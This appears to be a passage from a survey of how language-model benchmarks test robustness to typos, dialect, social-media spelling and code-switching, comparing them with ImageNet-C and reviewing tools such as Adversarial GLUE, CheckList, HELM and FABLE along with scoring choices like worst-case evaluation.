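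A model may understand a dialect without being able to write it. A user might write "kindly do the needful and prepone the delivery", Indian English for "please do what is necessary and bring the delivery forward". Current models usually understand this but answer in Standard American English. Painter and colleagues therefore also trained versions on answers converted by rule into Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

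For one model, Llama 3.1, two speakers of each variety compared answers from the dialect-trained version with answers from a version without that training. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect-trained version more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English.

Rewarding the model for using dialect features did not improve on this. The method that produced the most features, as counted by the classifier that set the reward, never came first when people or another language model picked the most dialectal answer. Painter and colleagues point out that the underlying list of features records which ones occur in a variety, not which ones make a text sound like it. This further training changed the models' writing noticeably but had little consistent effect on their test scores, so a test of understanding is a poor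 measure of how well a model writes a dialect.

### Which remedies carry over?

A remedy is most useful if it also helps with variation its designers didn't anticipate. Training on noise can do this for spelling, since Karpukhin and colleagues' model handled real mistakes better after training on random edits. It may also help a little with other kinds of noise. Tao and colleagues found that training on either altered characters or missing words lowered a model's sensitivity to character noise from 0.30 to 0.17 and to word noise from 0.17 to 0.15. These figures measure sensitivity rather than accuracy, so they don't show how many more answers the model would get right.

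Many studies of noise training don't show whether it makes models more robust in general, because they train and test on the same kind of change to the text. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, tested four models this way on eight kinds of change. They found that training helped most with the changes that had originally hurt a model most. This finding can help in choosing what to train on, but it doesn't show whether the training helps with other kinds of text.

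Training on random typos made little difference to how well Karpukhin and colleagues' model translated social-media text. On the Reddit comments in MTNT, its score went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. They call this finding preliminary because they tried few kinds of noise. A plausible explanation is that the comments contain few misspellings, and many of their unusual forms are far from the standard word. For example, changing one letter at random never turns "catholique" ("Catholic") into "catho". Noise that imitates social-media writing might work better.

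ByT5's results show that reading bytes helps a model with new kinds of spelling even without special training. Whether a byte-level model also gains more from noise training depends on the noise. When the training text also contained spaced capitals, ByT5's loss on them fell from 24.4 points to 8.7, while mT5's fell only from 34.4 to 32.0. With deleted letters, mT5 gained more, as its loss fell from 18.3 points to 10.2 and ByT5's from 11.4 to 8.2. But a byte-level model has no obvious advantage on a dialect sentence whose words all have their usual spelling.

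Training on one dialect does not reliably help with another. After training on rule-generated Australian, Indian or Northern British English, Llama 3.1 scored 2 to 5 points higher on African American English (AAE) than before, Gemma 3 scored 2 to 4 points lower, and Qwen3 moved by up to 3 points in either direction. A developer who wants a model to handle AAE therefore needs to test it on AAE, even after training it on other dialects.

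## Why did text have no clean counterpart to image corruptions?

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a program adds fog to it. Researchers who test vision models can therefore corrupt thousands of images automatically without rechecking the labels. The same approach is riskier with text, because changing one letter can change what a sentence means. It also doesn't suit dialect, social-media spelling or code-switching, which are ways of writing rather than damage to a text. Typing slips and scanning errors are the closest counterparts to image corruptions.

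### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, long the standard test of robustness to image corruptions. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Three imitate electronic noise, such as the grain in low-light photographs, four imitate blur, such as that from a moving or badly focused camera, and four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The other four are digital alterations, namely changed contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, and Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on the corrupted images.

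Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides an object, for example, while extra brightness seldom does. To put them on one scale, the researchers divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. The corruption error for one kind of corruption is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

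Suppose AlexNet's error rates in fog are 54%, 62%, 70%, 78% and 86%, and a newer network's are 32%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 68%. The sums are 350 and 250, so the newer network's corruption error for fog is 250/350, or 71%. The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images from each of its error rates in fog. If the clean error rates are 44% for AlexNet and 24% for the newer network, the sums become 350 − 5 × 44 = 130 and 250 − 5 × 24 = 130, so the relative corruption error is 100%. The newer network makes fewer mistakes in fog, but fog raises both networks' summed error rates by the same amount.

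ResNet-50 is much more accurate than AlexNet and had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in relative robustness between AlexNet and the ResNets. Similarly, GPT-5 scored far higher than Llama 3.1 8B on misspelled questions but lost just as many points because of the misspellings.

ImageNet-C is a clean test because it meets four conditions. The right answer stays the same, so a new mistake is the network's fault. Researchers can raise or lower the severity. The damage comes from a camera, the weather or a file format, so removing it takes away nothing that anyone meant to express. Finally, developers can keep the corruptions out of the training images, so that a good score shows an ability to handle something new. Everyday writing meets these conditions less well:

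| | Same right answer? | Graded severity? | Cause outside the author? | Absent from training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image corruptions | Nearly always | Yes | Yes | Only if developers select the images |
| Typos | Usually, if there are few | Roughly | Mostly | Not in web text |
| Social-media spelling | Usually | Roughly | No | Not in web text |
| Dialect | Only after careful rewriting | No | No | Not in web text |
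| Code-switching | Only after careful translation | Roughly | No | Not in web text |

### Does the right answer stay the same?

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) points out that an altered image that looks like the original generally keeps its label. But a sentence can look almost unchanged and express the opposite opinion. One reason is that text is discrete, a difference from images that Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) note in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*. A program can make every pixel in a photograph slightly darker, but the smallest possible edit to text changes a whole character and may produce another word.

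Changing one letter can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "The film is now worth seeing" becomes "The film is not worth seeing". Swapping two letters turns "united" into "untied". Typos in numbers are even harder to detect, because almost any changed digit gives another valid number, and nothing in "take 3 tablets" shows that the writer meant 2. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023) therefore recommends correcting misspelled words but generally leaving changed numbers alone.

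In dialect text, a simulated typo can change the meaning in a way that a program designed for SAE would miss. In AAE, "He be walking to school" means that he habitually walks to school, while "He walking to school" means that he is walking there now, a difference linguists call aspect. A program that imitates careless typing by dropping "be" would therefore change the right answer to a question such as "Is he on his way to school?", but a checker built for SAE would flag both sentences as mistakes.

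Artificial code-switching can change a sentence's meaning through mistranslation. A program that replaces English nouns with French ones might turn "We had lunch on the bank" into "We had lunch on the banque", which changes a riverbank into a financial institution. Social-media spelling is safer, since "u" and "you" mean the same, but whether a spelling change affects the correct answer still depends on the task. Shortening "sooo good" to "so good" keeps a review positive but may lower a rating of how enthusiastic it is.

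Researchers have tried to prevent such accidents with rules about which words a program may alter. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) limited edits to the inner letters of words and excluded very common words and words of fewer than four letters. These rules protect "now" and "not", but "united" can still be altered. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) reports that swapping letters in every word sometimes made passages hard even for people, so it altered only 7.1% of the words, mostly ones that mattered for the question. *NLP Verification* (2024) left out edits that add a negation to medical queries or remove one, because such edits made the labels ambiguous.

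Such rules make a test fairer but less realistic, because people do mistype "not". A program that never alters short words, or that alters mainly important words, distributes its typos differently from a human typist.

Corrupting an image can also invalidate its label. *SwordBench* (2026) omits the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. Because this problem appears at the extreme end of a severity scale, researchers can anticipate it and stop at a lower level, but a text can lose its meaning after a single edit.

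### An audit of automatically altered text

The most thorough check of altered text is *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which applied 14 methods of altering text to five of the GLUE tasks. The methods included typos, synonyms, rephrased sentences and irrelevant additions. Most of them searched for changes that would make BERT or RoBERTa give a wrong answer.

The researchers first filtered the results automatically. They kept a text only if it also fooled models other than the one it was designed for, and discarded texts in which a word-level method had changed more than 15% of the words. Five trained crowd workers then judged each remaining text, and it stayed in the benchmark if at least four of them chose the original answer.

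The paper's abstract reports that around 90% of the altered texts either changed the meaning or misled the human raters. The detailed results don't support so high a figure. The automatic filter removed 60–80% of the texts, many of them because they failed to fool a second model, which doesn't measure whether people could understand them. Of the texts that people judged, 30–40% failed because the raters disagreed and another 20–30% because the raters agreed on a different answer.

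At the midpoints of these ranges, the automatic filter removes 700 of 1,000 altered texts. Of the remaining 300, raters disagree on about 105 and another 75 have a new answer, which leaves 120. People therefore rejected about 60% of the texts they saw. This is still a serious problem, because a model that responds correctly to a changed meaning is marked wrong and looks less robust than it is.

These methods probably make the problem worse by searching for edits that change a model's answer. If an edit reverses the meaning of a sentence, a good model will change its answer, and the program will record a success. The search therefore tends to collect edits that change the correct answer too. ImageNet-C avoids this because it tests every network on the same corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure average-case performance, which they distinguish from the worst case, in which someone tailors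 the damage to a particular classifier.

Typos did better in the audit than other changes to words. The table shows how much the raters agreed before the researchers removed disputed texts, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Task | Typos | Similar words from word vectors | Replacements suggested by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (SST-2) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
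| Inference (MNLI) | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Inference (RTE) | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Typos had the highest agreement in every row, probably because a reader can see that "fo01ish" is "foolish", whereas a wrongly chosen synonym looks like what the writer meant. People also have trouble choosing replacements that preserve meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers replaced words to mislead a sentiment classifier. Other readers judged that only 58% of the texts that misled it still expressed the intended sentiment.

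A program that inserts typos at random, rather than to fool a model, does not select for edits that change the meaning. Moradi and Samwald's program, for example, chose words at random and never deleted their first or last letter. The audit is therefore a strong warning about replaced words and targeted edits, but a weaker one about ordinary typos.

### How severe is a typo?

In ImageNet-C, higher severity means a physically stronger corruption, such as thicker fog or more blur. The nearest equivalent for typos is the number of edits, but the same number of edits can do very different amounts of harm.

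*PerturbScore* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a news item about Apple recalling laptop batteries, which BERT classified as science and technology with a probability of 100%. When a program designed to mislead BERT replaced five words, BERT classified the item as business with a probability of 81%. When another program instead replaced five words at random, BERT still classified it as science and technology, with a probability of 90%. Two automatic similarity measures rated the random version slightly further from the original, although it affected BERT's classification less.

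The researchers addressed this by measuring each edit's effect inside the model, whose vectors can change by small amounts, as pixels can. For each edit, they searched for the smallest change to the vectors that shifted the model's output as much as the edit did. The size of that change is the edit's score, and they trained a second network to predict it. This gives text a continuous scale, but unlike the thickness of fog in an image, an edit's score depends on the model used to compute it. An edit that is severe for BERT may be mild for a model with a different tokenizer.

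Even a percentage can be ambiguous. *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (2023) defines three levels of misspelling, which alter 10%, 20% and 33% of a sentence. In its example of the highest level, "what is the meaning of veronica in english?" becomes a sentence that begins "wuhitatf isop the cmemaningc". Six of the eight words contain errors, so the percentage evidently isn't the share of words misspelled. Text altered by 33% in another study might be much more readable.

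Dialect has no severity scale. A researcher can count the African American English features in a sentence, but a sentence with two isn't more damaged than a sentence with one. Code-switching has the Code-Mixing Index, but a natural sentence and a very unnatural one scored nearly the same on it.

### What counts as noise?

Fields that deal with physical signals define noise narrowly. Al Sharou, Li and Specia (2021), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Noise in Natural Language Processing*, point out that speech researchers count traffic or a poor microphone as noise, but treat a speaker's accent as variation. Similarly, researchers who convert scanned pages to text count a stained background as noise, but not a person's handwriting.

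Language researchers have used the word "noise" for almost anything unusual. Al Sharou and colleagues' list includes misspellings, British spellings such as "centre", informal forms such as "wanna", whole texts in dialect, emoji and code-switching. They don't think all of this needs correcting, so they distinguish harmful noise from useful noise. Harmful noise consists of "any unwanted disturbances that are either harmful or useless or both", where the harm may be to the intended meaning or to a system's performance. Useful noise serves a purpose and carries meaning that matters for the task or the system.

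To apply the distinction, they fine-tuned BERT on three sets of tweets, removing one kind of noise at a time. A kind counted as useful if removing it lowered the score. Converting everything to lower case made BERT worse at detecting offensive language, where capitals often signal shouting, but better at judging sentiment and finding informative tweets about COVID-19. Removing only the harmful kinds of noise gave better scores than removing all of them or none.

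However, a score can change for reasons that have little to do with language. Removing user names hurt sentiment analysis most, which the researchers attribute to the data. The texts were comments about airlines, and 32.0% of those that mentioned Virgin America were positive, compared with 10.9% of those that mentioned United. BERT had apparently learned which airlines customers preferred. Removing non-English words lowered all three scores, but these words were mostly names, so the result is weak evidence about code-switching.

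AAE illustrates Borenstein's objection that this approach can count a group's way of writing as a defect. Models solved more of the ReDial problems when they first rephrased the AAE versions in SAE. Judged by scores alone, AAE would therefore be harmful noise in that test, although it is neither random nor faulty.

This objection applies more to the experiments than to the written definition, which also mentions meaning and purpose. Al Sharou and colleagues themselves state that non-standard writing is not always noise. But we can't tell from a score whether the text or the model is at fault. This hardly matters for fog in an image, which carries no intended meaning, but treating dialect as corruption in a test assumes that the text is at fault.

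### Can training data leave the noise out?

Keeping corruptions out of the training data was fairly easy when researchers trained vision models on ImageNet alone, but much harder once they used billions of images from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression as in ImageNet-C. A model trained on LAION may therefore do well on ImageNet-C either because it can handle unfamiliar damage or because it saw similar damage in training.

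They therefore designed six distortions that are rare even on the web. For example, one rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes. LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and 70 from the new test on a standard measure of the distance between image collections. They also trained a model on the distortions to check that the images were still recognisable. Its accuracy on images cut into bent vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so most of those images must have kept enough information to be identified correctly.

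Web text almost certainly has the same problem, because people post typos, slang, dialect and mixed languages there. Common misspellings probably appear more often in a current model's training data than many correctly spelled technical terms do. Researchers can't check what the leading commercial models were trained on, because the developers don't publish the data.

How much prior exposure matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who types "doctro" to a chatbot needs a sensible reply, whether or not the typo appeared in the model's training data. Prior exposure is a problem for a researcher who wants to show that larger models have become better at handling unfamiliar text in general. That researcher could follow the example of *LAION-C* and invent distortions that no one has written, such as replacing every vowel with a different symbol, but the test would then no longer measure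 how well models handle everyday writing.

### How close do typing, scanning and speech errors come?

The closest attempt at a counterpart is *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), which tested models that combine pictures with captions. It used 17 image corruptions, most of them from ImageNet-C, and 16 changes to text. Eleven of the text changes, including keyboard slips ("bowk" for "bowl") and scanning errors ("app1es" for "apples"), had five levels of severity. Others had already tried to add "natural text corruptions" to classification tests, and several software toolkits offer similar edits.

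Unlike the images, the text needed a check that each edit preserved its meaning. Another language model compared each new caption with the original. If their meanings differed too much, the program tried again, up to 100 times, and discarded the caption if every attempt failed. Ten volunteers later reviewed 5,000 altered pairs each and judged that the caption matched the picture in 99% of them.

This is good evidence that simple typos can leave the answer intact, but the pictures made the captions easier to understand. In one of the paper's examples, a picture of apples in a strainer makes the meaning clear even though the caption has "fillet" for "filled". The safeguard may also have made the test too easy. Typos can cause errors in the model that compares the captions, so it may have rejected some that people would have understood and that would have been hardest for the tested models.

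Scanning errors come even closer to the classical idea of noise as a random disturbance of a signal, because the author may have written every word correctly. Borenstein considers them, along with speech recognition errors, the nearest match to that idea. Removing them almost always helps. In Borenstein's studies of historical newspapers, existing models worked well when scanning errors were rare, but frequent and severe errors called for specially adapted methods.

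Speech is a less clear case. Borenstein notes that recognition errors may depend on the input, and a speech recogniser might make more mistakes with an accent it has seldom heard. Transcripts also contain features that come from the speaker, such as fillers, which Zhu and colleagues imitated by inserting "um" and "you know" at natural pauses. Unlike a typo, a filler leaves the original words intact, and it may signal to the listener that the speaker is hesitating.

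A final check is whether artificial damage predicts the effect of real damage. For images, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that results on artificial blur tracked results on real blur. For typos, simulated and real errors had similar effects only when there were few of them. In the mathematics tests by Zhao and colleagues, simulated keyboard errors did about as much harm as errors from Wikipedia's edit history at 10 per 100 words, but far less at 70. A keyboard simulation that leaves numbers unchanged is therefore a reasonable counterpart to mild image corruption, but not to severe corruption, and it can't guarantee that the errors are new to the model.

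Dialect is more like a change of location in vision than like an image corruption. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained networks to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Error rates roughly doubled on shops in France, where the buildings and shopfronts look different. The French photographs were undamaged, and no filter could have turned them into American ones. Training on artificially altered images, which had helped with blur, made little difference.

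## How should benchmarks test for everyday language variation?

A benchmark for everyday writing has to keep the questions the same while changing their form to resemble what people write. No single method does both well. Programs that insert errors keep the questions the same but often produce text that nobody would write. Text collected from real users is natural, but it differs from edited prose in topic as well as form.

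### Four ways to build a test

Researchers have used four methods, which control different things and have different costs:

| Method | Example | What it controls | What it confounds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed perturbation | Random letter swaps | Topic and number of errors | Misspelling with lost information | Very low |
| Linguistic rules | VALUE | Topic and choice of grammatical features | Dialect with overuse or misuse of its features | Programming and checks by speakers |
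| Rewriting by speakers | ReDial | Topic and intended answer | Grammar, spelling, phrasing and clarity | Paid writers and checkers |
| Collecting natural text | TwitterAAE | Only what the collectors match | Form with topic, length and genre | Finding, labelling and licensing text |

With programmed perturbation, researchers can set the exact number of errors and repeat a test at several levels, but a good score may not carry over to real text. In their 2021 survey, Wang and colleagues found that few researchers had examined whether robustness to artificial changes correlates with robustness to natural ones. They cite research on images in which robustness to artificial changes brought little or no robustness to natural ones.

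Rules let researchers introduce one grammatical feature at a time, as Pan and colleagues did. But rules are less suited to estimating a dialect's total effect, which they understated for most models on ReDial.

Speakers who rewrite exam questions add vocabulary and conversational phrasing that rules leave out. But they change many things at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a drop in performance. They may also phrase someone else's question differently from one of their own.

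Natural text avoids that problem but gives up control over content. Collectors can recover some control by matching the type of text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses the International Corpus of English alongside TwitterAAE. The corpus has sections of about a million words each from countries such as India, Jamaica and Canada. Each section is meant to be 60% speech and 40% writing, from conversations and broadcasts to letters and school essays. Differences between sections are therefore less likely to come from genre, although the speakers still talk about different things. Local teams followed the corpus guidelines unevenly, so the benchmark uses only the nine cleanest sections. The licence doesn't allow the benchmark's developers to redistribute the texts.

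A fifth option is to collect what people wrote and then have someone write a standard version, as Náplava and colleagues did with Czech sentences from a translation website. This gives real errors and two versions of every sentence. The same method could work for dialect if AAE speakers typed their own questions and people fluent in both varieties wrote the SAE versions. The main risk is that an editor also clears up ambiguities, which would make the standard version easier for reasons unrelated to dialect.

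### CheckList and the toolkits that followed

In 2020 and 2021, several groups released software that made programmed tests easy to run. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, which borrows from the way engineers test software. The user fills in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or typos, and the columns are three kinds of test:

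- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which a model should not label negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the model's answer the same.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer one way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

The typo test is an invariance test. The program takes a tweet to an airline, such as "@SouthwestAir no thanks", and swaps two neighbouring letters to give "thakns". The model fails if its answer changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. The table shows how often five sentiment models from 2019 failed this test, and how often they failed when the program added a random link or user name instead:

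| Model | Letter swap | Random link or user name |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 5.6% | 9.6% |
| Google | 10.2% | 13.4% |
| Amazon | 10.4% | 24.8% |
| BERT | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| RoBERTa | 3.8% | 7.4% |

All five models were more sensitive to an irrelevant link or user name than to a typo. Without such a comparison, a typo test can make a model's general sensitivity to small changes in the input look like a specific weakness with spelling.

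An invariance test can be run without correct answers, so it works on any unlabelled tweets, but it measures consistency instead of accuracy. A model that labels every tweet negative always passes, and changing a wrong answer to the right one after a typo counts as a failure. Failure rates from CheckList are therefore not comparable with the drops in accuracy that other studies report.

CheckList helped people find bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 participants two hours to test a BERT model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Participants without CheckList found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, while those with its list of abilities and sentence templates found 6.2. Each group had only six people, and the experiment covered only minimum functionality tests. Microsoft's own team also used CheckList to find previously unknown bugs in its commercial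 model during a five-hour session.

*Robustness Gym* (2021) combined four kinds of evaluation in one program: altered text, attacks designed to fool a model, separate test sets, and subpopulations, which are groups of examples within an existing test set that share a feature. A case study with a team that built sentiment models found performance drops of 18% or more.

*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) is the largest collection, with 117 transformations, which alter text, and 23 filters, which select it. Researchers submitted these as short programs in return for co-authorship. Only some concern everyday writing. "Butter Fingers" imitates typing slips and another transformation removes accents, but others produce Pig Latin or Yoda's word order. The code-mixing filter is also useful because it can find sentences that already mix languages.

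Contributors also tagged the transformations by their effect on meaning, with labels such as "always preserved" and "possibly changed", so researchers can leave out those that might change it. But a tag is a contributor's judgment of a transformation's usual effect, and doesn't guarantee that a particular sentence keeps its meaning. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting each example by hand may give better results, though researchers would have to repeat that work for every new task.

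These toolkits mostly test one kind of change at a time, but a hurried message may have a typo, a missing apostrophe and no punctuation. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since four kinds of change at six levels each, counting zero as a level, give 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches for combinations that lower a model's score a lot while keeping the text close to the original. On pairs of Quora questions, the changes were typos, synonyms, contractions and punctuation.

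Some of the most informative combinations in the experiments involved several changes at once, which supports testing changes together. However, the program measures closeness with automatic similarity scores, so like other searches for damaging edits, it may select changes that reverse the meaning, and people need to check its results.

### HELM's mild noise

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* introduced HELM in 2022, a benchmark that made robustness a routine measurement instead of a separate study. The paper tested 30 models on 16 main tasks and, where possible, measured robustness and fairness on the same questions as accuracy.

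The noise was milder than in most typo studies. A program lowercased the text, shortened phrases such as "it is" to "it's", and put one to three spaces between words. It also gave each word a 10% chance of being replaced with a misspelling from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. Many words aren't on the list, so the program misspelled fewer than 10% of all words. "It is a separate question" might become "it's a seperate question", with uneven spacing.

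HELM classifies typos under robustness and dialect under fairness. This makes sense because typos are accidents and a dialect is a group's way of speaking, but HELM produced both kinds of text in much the same way. Its dialect program replaced Standard American English words with African American English ones from VALUE's vocabulary list and changed no grammar.

The developers doubted that these replacements simulated AAE well. They expected the method to exaggerate any disadvantage, since the program replaced words wherever it could. But word replacement alone may well understate the effect of AAE, since even grammatical rules understated it on ReDial.

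HELM has no robustness or fairness scores for summarisation. Misspelling a yes-or-no question does not change its answer, but it is less clear whether the ideal summary of a news article should change when a program rewrites some of the article's words in AAE. The summary might use the new words or the standard ones, and a score based on overlap with a single reference summary would penalise one of them. Wang and colleagues describe the same difficulty for text generation in general, where researchers lack a reliable way to compare two open-ended answers.

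This omission matters more now than it did in 2022, because people often use chat assistants to write emails, summaries and stories.

### Why does worst-case scoring give larger drops?

HELM's noise was mild, but its scoring was strict. For each question, the model received the lowest score it achieved on any version:

R = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n,

where R is the robustness score, n is the number of questions, and m₁ to mₙ are the model's lowest scores on each question, counting the original as one of the versions. If a model answers nine versions correctly and one wrongly, it gets no credit for that question.

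Take an invented model that answers five questions, each in its original form and in three altered forms:

| Question | Original | Lower case | Typos | Extra spaces | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
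| Score | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Each change makes the model miss one question it had answered correctly. Averaged over the three altered forms, its score falls by 20 points, from 80% to 60%. In the worst case it falls by 60 points, to 20%, because each change affects a different question. If all three had affected the same question, both drops would have been 20 points.

Worst-case scores also depend on how many versions of each question a test uses. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any version correctly, whether or not the text is noisy, and its mistakes on different versions are independent. Its chance of getting all four versions of a question right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so worst-case scoring would show a drop of 24 points even though noise has no effect on the model. With eight versions, the drop would be 47 points. Worst-case results are therefore comparable only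 if the tests use the same number of versions, and part of any drop may be ordinary instability rather than an effect of noise.

This affects how to read HELM's most striking result, in which TNLG v2's score on NarrativeQA, a test with short answers to questions about books and films, fell from 72.6% to 38.9%. TNLG v2 was a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion weights, and before the changes it was the third most accurate of the 30 models on this task. The fall shows that its answers were very sensitive to lower case, spacing and a few misspellings. It doesn't show that a single untidy question would have got an answer half as good, because that depends on the average score over noisy versions.

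Worst-case scoring can put a weak model far below chance. In a test of recognising toxic comments, where guessing would be right about half the time, OPT-175B scored 51.3% on one group of comments and 8.8% in the worst case. Its answers must have changed between versions of the same comment, and worst-case scoring counted nearly every change against it.

The average score over noisy versions estimates how often a typical user gets a good answer, while the worst-case score shows whether accidental details can change that answer. The worst case matters when, for example, people might rephrase a request until a safeguard fails. For everyday typing, the average should be the main result. Dhole and colleagues also built *NL-Augmenter* to measure average performance, and planned to add the worst case later. *Brittlebench* falls between the two because its summary score averages over questions but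 uses the change that most harms each model.

HELM's developers soon stopped testing models on altered questions. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) explains that the robustness and fairness scores, at least in their simple form, had followed accuracy closely. That is a good reason to leave them out of a ranking, but it is weak evidence that noise doesn't matter. Some of the correlation was built in, since the original question counted as one of the versions and a model's robustness score could never be higher than its accuracy. The correlation also doesn't show how far scores fell on altered questions. If every model lost 20 points, accuracy and robustness would still correlate perfectly.

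Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its documentation. HELM still has a web page for each benchmark, but it is no longer a source of new methods.

### Non-native English in real requests

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested the kind of long answers that HELM had left out. They collected about 174,000 writing requests that people had made to chatbots in English or Chinese, including requests for summaries, emails, translations and fiction. They then had a language model, Qwen3-32B, translate Chinese requests into English of varying quality to create FABLE, a set of 190,911 English variants.

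The translations vary in five features, each with four levels, taken from a scheme for marking essays by learners of English: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). In a translation at the lowest level on every feature, a request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", while the most fluent version has "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates". Other translations mix the levels, for example good spelling with poor organisation, so that the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

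Thirty-four open models were given the same 5,000 variants. Misspellings and grammatical mistakes in the requests mostly did not carry over into the answers, but weaker content, vocabulary and organisation did. For example, a poorly organised request tended to get a less well organised answer. The finding about content, vocabulary and organisation comes from only three of the models, which had 8 to 20 billion parameters.

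Another language model rated the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5. The rating rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each level that a feature of the request improved, so moving one feature from the lowest level to the highest would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size added about 0.21 points.

Spelling mattered even though the models didn't copy the mistakes. A correctly spelled answer can still miss the point of a misspelled request. Mechanics and content had the largest effects on quality, ahead of vocabulary and grammar. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that surface mistakes contribute less to the disparity than vocabulary and the organisation of ideas.

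The content result is harder to interpret. At the lowest content level, the translator's instructions called for ideas that were "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", and following them would remove information from the request. The model that rated the answers was given a fluent, complete translation instead of the request that the chatbot had received, so it could mark an answer down for missing details that the chatbot never saw. Human raters gave 100 of the 190,911 translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, and the score hardly depended on the content level. This is reassuring, but the sample is small.

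The five features were also hard to separate. Translations with poor organisation often had poor content too, so Zhou and colleagues left organisation out of their main analysis of answer quality. They kept it in their analysis of whether answers mirror requests, where they also found that, oddly, better grammar and mechanics went with slightly weaker answers. The estimates for individual features are therefore less certain than the general finding that less fluent requests received worse answers.

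FABLE shows that researchers can test long answers by using a judge instead of a fixed correct answer, but the judge introduces errors of its own. Its ratings correlated at 0.55 with those of two people, who agreed with each other fairly well. The requests were also written by a model imitating Chinese-influenced learner English, and nobody has shown that the tested models would respond the same way to requests from real learners.

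### What a credible test needs

Researchers should report how many words a test changes, not just how many characters, and base their main result on a realistic error rate. Measured rates range from about 2 errors per 100 words in Reddit comments to errors in 22% of tokens in essays by learners of Czech. Results at a 50% error rate can show where a model breaks down, but they don't describe ordinary use. Researchers should also repeat the test with several random sets of typos. For dialect, they should likewise report how often each feature appears in the test and how often speakers use it.

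Benchmarks should have people answer the same altered questions as the model, without seeing the originals. If noise lowers the model's score by 8 points and people's by 6, much of the model's drop probably comes from information the noise removed. Most studies have no such baseline. At best, they ask people whether an altered sentence still makes sense.

Benchmarks should include each question in both standard and varied wording and report both scores. Numbers and any names that software will check, such as function names, should stay the same in both versions. Counting badly formatted answers separately also helps. Liang and colleagues warn that strict scoring sometimes penalises correct answers in the wrong format. If unusual wording leads a model to answer more conversationally, its score under such scoring will fall even if the answer is correct.

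People who use the language variety themselves should check the text for meaning and for whether anyone would write it that way. Someone who doesn't use it may take a normal sentence for a mistake or accept one that no speaker would produce. The checkers need to see whole items, including the vocabulary, which the speakers who checked VALUE examined less closely than its grammar rules.

Finally, a test should report results for each group of users, because an average can hide a large gap. Suppose a model answers 90% of 950 questions in SAE correctly and 60% of 50 questions in AAE. Its overall score is 88.5%, only 1.5 points below its SAE score. The AAE score would also be imprecise, since with 50 questions chance could move it by about 14 points in either direction. With 1,000 AAE questions, the margin would shrink to about 3 points.

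## When is a performance drop a fairness problem?

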